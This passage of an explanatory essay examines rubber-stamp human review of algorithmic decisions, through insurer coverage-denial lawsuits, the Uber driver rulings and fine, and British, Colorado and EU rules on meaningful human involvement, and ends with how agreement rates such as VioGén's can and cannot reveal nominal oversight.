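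In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims, including one that UnitedHealth had acted in bad faith. He held that federal Medicare law, which regulates how insurers make coverage decisions, displaced state-law claims that would require a court to judge whether those decisions were reasonable. The two surviving claims, for breach of contract and of the related duty of good faith, rest on a statement in UnitedHealth's plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care.

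The lawsuit survived because of those job titles. The court can't use state law to decide whether nH Predict was a reasonable way to ration nursing care, but it can decide whether the people named in the contract did what it specified. An insurer could respond by giving its physicians more time and power, or by rewriting the sentence in the contract. If it rewrote the sentence, Medicare's rules on who must review a denial would still apply, but members would lose the promise their contract claims depend on.

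UnitedHealth wanted to limit discovery at first to whether it had used nH Predict instead of physicians for these plaintiffs, but the court refused in September 2025 (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce a wide range of documents, granting at least part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, connect that ruling to the plan documents, because the plaintiffs' claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that clinicians would decide.

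In its May *Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota expected the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. That date may slip, because on September 1 the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer, extended the plaintiffs' deadline for naming experts and asked both sides to propose other extensions. Neither this court nor the one in California has yet found that software, rather than a clinician, made the decisions.

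### The insurer, the tool or the doctor

Most of the formal blame has gone to the insurers. Neither lawsuit names a medical director as a defendant. After ProPublica's investigation, a U.S. House committee asked Cigna for documents, and ProPublica reported that several state and federal regulators were also examining the company's practice. By contrast, the lawyers who signed false citations fared worse than their firms. The difference is probably that the lawyers themselves owed a duty to the court, while the patients are suing over promises that insurers made in their plans.

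ProPublica named several of the physicians and published how many claims three of them had denied. The figures show who signed the denials, but not who designed the process, set the pace or decided which records the doctors would see. The three did not respond to ProPublica, so their accounts of the work are missing.

Much of the argument has been about the tools. The plaintiffs emphasise the algorithms to prove that a doctor did not decide, while Cigna emphasises how simple its matching program is to prove that a doctor did. Cigna's defence is awkward for its medical directors because it implies that one of them, Dopke, made 121,000 medical judgements in two months. If the directors only pushed a button, they are less to blame for each refusal, but Cigna broke its promise.

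The medical directors are therefore not clear examples of Elish's moral crumple zone. Their signatures may help to protect the company, as a crumple zone would, but lawsuits and official inquiries have focused on the company rather than the doctors who signed. It is unknown whether a jury would also focus on the company, because the mock-juror studies were about radiologists, not doctors who work for insurers.

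### Laws that describe the review

California's older rule specified who could refuse care as medically unnecessary, but was less specific about what that person had to do. This allowed Cigna to argue that a doctor who signs a batch has decided every claim in it. Since 2023, several legislatures have tried to close that gap.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or other qualified professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. Cigna insists that PxDx is not an algorithm, but that would not exempt it from the ban, since Cigna itself calls PxDx software. The law also covers reviews done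 after treatment.

| Rule | What the reviewer must do | Limit on software or other advice |
|---|---|---|
| California, before SB 1120 | Be licensed and competent in the clinical issues | Only a qualified professional may deny care |
| California SB 1120 (2025) | Consider the provider's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | Software may not deny, delay or modify care |
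| Texas SB 815 (2025) | Existing review rules continue to apply | An automated system may not make an adverse decision, even partly |
| Arizona HB 2175 (July 2026) | Review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement | The medical director may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |
| Federal Medicare Advantage rules | Have expertise relevant to the service | The decision must take account of the patient's history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes |

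*Rules for refusing care as medically unnecessary, in simplified form.*

Arizona's law responds most directly to batch signing because it requires an individual review of each denial. Texas instead limits what the software may do. This avoids having to judge how hard a doctor thought, but it raises the question of when a recommendation becomes part of a decision. If software selects 50 claims for refusal and a doctor agrees with all of them, the insurer and the patient will disagree about whether the software took part in the decision.

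In January 2026, the federal government expanded software's role in traditional Medicare with a six-state trial in which technology companies use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request, but the company that arranges the clinician's review earns a share of the money that refusals save.

None of the rules in the table sets a minimum time per case. A fixed minimum would be crude, since a doctor can reject a simple claim quickly or stare at a screen without reading it. But the time spent can still show that a recorded review was impossible, since nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. Data protection regulators face the same difficulty when they assess whether a human reviewer took a real part in a decision.

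A regulator could learn more by sampling signed denials, having independent doctors read the full files, and counting the claims that the medical director should have approved. It could also insert a few test claims whose records plainly justify the treatment although the billing code does not. A medical director who sees only the codes would wrongly deny all of them, and the regulator would then know that the fault lay in what the insurer showed the doctor.

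State laws also generally don't apply to plans in which the employer pays medical claims itself and hires an insurer only to process them. Most Americans with health coverage through a job are in such plans. For them, what the plan documents promise may matter more than SB 1120 or its equivalents. If those documents say that a medical director will decide, Drozd's reading suggests that a signature alone is not enough.

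## Laws that ask whether the human reviewer did anything

American insurance rules generally require a qualified person to make the decision to refuse care. European data protection law instead restricts decisions that a company bases "solely" on automated processing, so a company may escape the restrictions if it can point to a person who took part.

The main rule is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to step in.

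Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company could call an employee a reviewer, have her press a button after the software has decided, and argue that the article no longer applies. Under guidelines that European regulators endorsed in 2018, a company can't avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Her title doesn't determine whether the rule applies, so courts and regulators have to find out what she did.

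### Uber's fraud reviewers

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers objected to opaque algorithms the companies used to manage, fine and dismiss them, according to the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court.

One case concerned drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud. Uber notified them that it had deactivated their accounts, which cut off their work through the app and much of their income, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the ruling. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* notes that Uber told them the decision was final.

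Uber argued that its software only flagged suspicious patterns. It said that employees on a specialist risk team then investigated, and that two of them had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone. In 2021 a district court accepted this account and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

The Court of Appeal overturned that finding. Nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers before deactivating them, and Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the employees had. The court concluded that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The decisions therefore counted as solely automated, even though Uber said two people had approved each one.

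The employees may have opened the files, but Uber lost largely because it had not shown enough of what they did. It held the records of their work and could have shown what they examined, how long they took and how often they cleared a driver whom the software had flagged. A company that relies on a human reviewer therefore needs evidence of the review, not just an organisation chart that includes a risk team.

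The lack of any conversation with the driver is weaker evidence. An investigator can study trip records closely without calling the driver, or call the driver and ignore the answer. But in a fraud case the driver may know something the records don't show, such as why he cancelled so many trips in one evening, and an investigator who never asks has only the data the software had already used.

The court also ordered Uber to tell the drivers which factors had counted against them and roughly how much weight each carried. Uber could not withhold that explanation by calling it a trade secret, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not complied for two drivers. The drivers' union, ADCU, reported penalties of €584,000 in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*.

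A far larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers. CNIL, the French regulator, had received the original complaint. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority objected to Uber temporarily deactivating drivers for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivating others for low customer ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention".

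That made it an easier case than the one in Amsterdam, because when nobody reviews a decision, the regulator doesn't have to judge whether the review was real. The 2023 ruling is still the better guide for a company that employs reviewers. According to *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026), Uber is appealing the fine and says that people are now involved in these decisions. If anyone challenges that statement, Uber will again have to show what those people do.

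### One vacancy and two ways of reviewing

Lawmakers have since written more detailed tests, and one hiring example shows how they differ. Suppose an employer receives 200 applications for an accounting job. Software scores each applicant out of 100, and a recruiter with the title "hiring reviewer" sees the ranked list.

In the quick version, she selects the bottom 180 names, clicks "reject", and interviews some of the other 20. In the careful version, she spends about five minutes on each of the 200 applications, nearly 17 hours in total. She can move anyone up or down the list, and she writes a short note on each person. An applicant ranked 143rd gets a rejection email either way and can't tell from it which version she used.

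### Britain: "no meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision is based on profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that particular kinds of involvement do or don't count as meaningful.

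The same Act sets a much lower bar for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. The recruiter in the quick version had that opportunity, since she could have opened any of the 180 applications. Under this test, that would be enough to keep the decisions from counting as entirely automated, whereas the ordinary test requires her to have used the opportunity.

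Earlier guidance on AI from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, expected reviewers to weigh up the system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors and have the authority to go against it. The ICO's March 2026 draft update "reinforces" its long-standing view of human involvement, according to *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* on the law blog Inside Privacy. The final guidance was due later in 2026, according to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, which gives software that screens CVs or ranks candidates as a textbook example of automated decision-making.

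The careful version should pass this test, but the quick version would almost certainly fail it for the 180 people the recruiter rejected unread. Her careful interviews with the top 20 would not help, because the test applies to the decision about each applicant.

A British employer that fails the test now faces fewer restrictions than before. The old Article 22 prohibited solely automated decisions unless an exception applied. The new articles allow most of these decisions and keep strict limits mainly for those that use sensitive data, such as health information. But the employer must tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

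Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that employers can therefore either redesign the process so that a person is really involved, or admit that it is automated and provide the safeguards. Admitting it could take much less staff time. If 5 percent of the 180 rejected applicants asked for a human review, and each review took half an hour, the employer would spend four and a half hours on them instead of 17 on the full list. The employer would then have little reason to invent a nominal reviewer, which may be the best argument for the more permissive law. The argument against it is that applicants have to know their rights and use them, and most rejected applicants simply apply for another job.

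Many employers don't seem to have chosen either option. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers and found that they often relied on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. That sample is too small to show how common this is across the country.

### Colorado: a score that someone saw

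The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, such as those about jobs, housing, loans and insurance, even when a human makes the final decision. A tool materially influences a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome.

The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on November 19, 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text. If a tool produces a score, rank or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the outcome. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided:

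- She independently reviewed substantial information other than the tool's output.
- She had "the time reasonably necessary" to do so.
- She had the authority to carry out her own review, and the expertise.
- Her decision was inconsistent with the output.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. If a manager hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer has no rebuttal.

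In an earlier draft, the August *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law asked for comments on two standards. The first focused on whether the decision-maker's judgement was independent of the output, and would have accepted evidence that she had recorded an opinion before seeing it. The second focused on how much other information she had analysed, and on her authority and understanding. The adopted list is closer to the second, but adds time. That seems sensible, given how often people in the heart-sound trial abandoned correct first answers.

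Business groups objected to the presumption. In Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the department to narrow it to the standard in the statute. The objection has some force, because the statute covers outputs that affect a decision, and a recruiter can see a score without being affected by it. But a rejected applicant cannot prove what the recruiter was thinking, whereas the employer can keep notes. The Amsterdam court placed much the same burden on Uber without a written presumption.

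In the quick version of the hiring example, the employer has no evidence to rebut the presumption. It must send the rejected applicant a notice within 30 days explaining the tool's role. The department's August draft of the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* also required the notice to describe the role of any human reviewer, so the employer would have had to describe the one-click rejection. In the careful version, the presumption still applies because the recruiter saw the scores, but her notes and her 17 hours of reading should rebut it.

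An applicant rejected with the help of a covered tool can also ask for a "meaningful human review", which the employer must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. The statute defines this in more detail than the British Act defines meaningful involvement. The reviewer must have the power to change the decision, be trained, consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output". The employer has 45 days to finish the review, and under the adopted rules AI "may not assist". But the reviewer must have access to information about the tool's output and the main factors behind it, so the original score could also influence the second decision.

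The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its practical force is uncertain. According to Staney, the adopted rules are not yet final, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation. Enforcement is also on hold until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

California's rules, which take effect on the same day, are more lenient about human review. They apply only where a tool substantially replaces human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a business can avoid them if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The test has no separate time requirement, but approving 180 applications in one click would not count as analysing them.

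### The European Union: a person who is able to intervene

Under the EU's AI Act, an employer can't avoid the rules for high-risk systems by adding a human reviewer. The Act classes software that filters or evaluates job applicants as high-risk. It exempts some tools that don't materially influence decisions, but not tools that profile people, and scoring applicants is profiling. The Act therefore covers both versions of the hiring example.

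Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mainly about design. The company that builds the system must make it possible for a person to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The company must also enable that person to stay aware of automation bias, which few laws mention by name. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

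These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and most other stand-alone high-risk systems.

The two articles ensure that someone can intervene but do much less to ensure that she does. A trained recruiter with full authority to override the software could still reject 180 people with one click. A regulator might argue that an employer who gives her half an hour for 200 applications has not provided the necessary support, but the Act sets no standard for how she must handle each case. It comes closest to setting one for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Cymek's pairs of inspectors lost this kind of independence when they could see each other's marks.

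Article 22 of the GDPR, which still applies in the EU, fills part of the gap. Under it, a decision with only a cursory human review would count as solely automated and be unlawful unless an exception applied. The EU's Court of Justice made the rule harder to evade in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a rejection based on a score might not become a human decision just because a recruiter clicks "reject".

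| Law | Quick version: 180 rejected with one click | Careful version: every application read |
|---|---|---|
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Automated, but usually lawful with safeguards | Outside the rules on automated decisions |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Covered, with a notice and a right to request human review | Presumed covered, but the employer can probably rebut this |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk duties apply | High-risk duties apply |
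| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Outside the prohibition |

*Likely treatment of the applicant ranked 143rd, in simplified form.*

### What is the reviewer there to do?

These laws differ partly because lawmakers want different things from the person in the loop and seldom say what they are. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish nine roles a human can serve in an automated decision. A person may be there to correct errors, to take over when the system fails, to give reasons for a decision, or to protect the dignity of the people it affects. Other roles are to slow the process down, to take responsibility, to connect the system with its users, to preserve a job, or to serve only as a sign that somebody is in charge.

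If the recruiter is there to correct errors, an employer should measure how many unfair rejections she catches. If she is there to protect applicants' dignity, it may matter more that she reads what they wrote and can explain the result, even if she rarely changes it. The Amsterdam court's concern that nobody had spoken to the drivers makes more sense if the reviewer's role is to protect dignity. A conversation might not have exposed many false accusations of fraud, but it would have given the drivers a hearing before they lost their income.

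The roles can also conflict. Software that hides the score until the recruiter has formed an opinion might help her correct errors, but it would make her slower and harder to use as a mere sign of oversight. Crootof, Kaminski and Price want lawmakers to decide which role the human should play and then provide the conditions for it. The Colorado rules do this better than most, since time, information and authority all help a reviewer catch mistakes. The British phrase "meaningful human involvement" could fit almost any of the nine roles.

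*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Maurice Chiodo and colleagues, 2025) classifies arrangements by how the human and the machine interact. In the simplest, a person monitors the system but has no real effect on its output. In another, the person acts once, at the end, for example by approving or rejecting a result. In the most involved, the person and the machine exchange questions and answers throughout. Chiodo and colleagues argue that British and EU law focuses on some of these arrangements without recognising how they fail, often for reasons outside the human's control. The law or an employer can then scapegoat a person for a failure that the design made likely.

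The recruiter in the quick version acts once, at the end. If the software has marked down everyone who took a career break, she can't see this in a ranked list of names and scores, and she can't question the software about it. An employer could still point to her click as the moment a human made the decision. She would then resemble Elish's moral crumple zone.

The laws offer the reviewer some protection because they place their duties on the organisation. Hennis stresses that under the GDPR the duty belongs to whichever company decides about the person, and a contract with a software supplier can't transfer it. The Dutch authority fined Uber, not the staff who ran its systems. But these laws don't stop an employer from disciplining a reviewer afterwards. Colorado's rules could make that easier, since an employer that wants to rebut the presumption will need records showing who reviewed each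 applicant and that she had enough time. A reviewer who signs such a record without having had enough time would be worse off than if she had no title.

### What a 95 percent agreement rate can prove

A regulator who suspects that human review is nominal often starts by checking how frequently the reviewer agrees with the machine. The best-known agreement rate comes from VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the software assigns a risk level, and the level determines how much protection the woman receives. An external audit by the Eticas Foundation (2022) reported that officers kept the software's level in 95 percent of cases.

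Critics often cite this as evidence that the software decides and the officers merely confirm. It may be true, but the figure alone can't show it. The agreement rate depends on the quality of the software as well as on the reviewer:

agreement rate = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)

Here *p* is the share of scores that are right, *f* is the share of right scores that officers change, and *c* is the share of wrong scores that they change. For example, two police forces might each have 1,000 cases and officers who never change a right score. In the first force, the software is right 95 percent of the time and officers correct all 50 mistakes. In the second, it is right 80 percent of the time, and officers correct 50 of its 200 mistakes and miss the other 150. Officers in both forces agree with the software in 95 percent of cases.

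According to the audit, officers using VioGén could raise the risk level but not lower it. An officer who thought a level was too high had to leave it alone, and the records would count this as agreement. Some of the 95 percent may therefore reflect a lack of authority rather than a lack of attention.

Disagreement rates are equally unreliable as evidence that a review is real. Hennis suggests that reviewers should reach a different outcome "often enough to prove the route is real", and Colorado accepts an inconsistent decision as evidence against the presumption. Treating disagreement as evidence is reasonable in a single case, since a recruiter who hires the candidate ranked 143rd has plainly not followed the ranking. But a disagreement target for a whole department would be easy to game, because a manager could tell reviewers to overturn one decision in twenty and they could pick the cases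 at random.

Outcomes would be more informative but are hard to interpret too. Police could check how often officers had raised the level for women who were later attacked. But a higher level brings more protection, which may prevent an attack, so an officer's best decisions could look like false alarms.

Planted errors, like those in the ALEX-3 experiment, would avoid that problem. Researchers could randomly lower some risk levels in copies of old files, which wouldn't affect anyone's protection, and see whether officers restored them.
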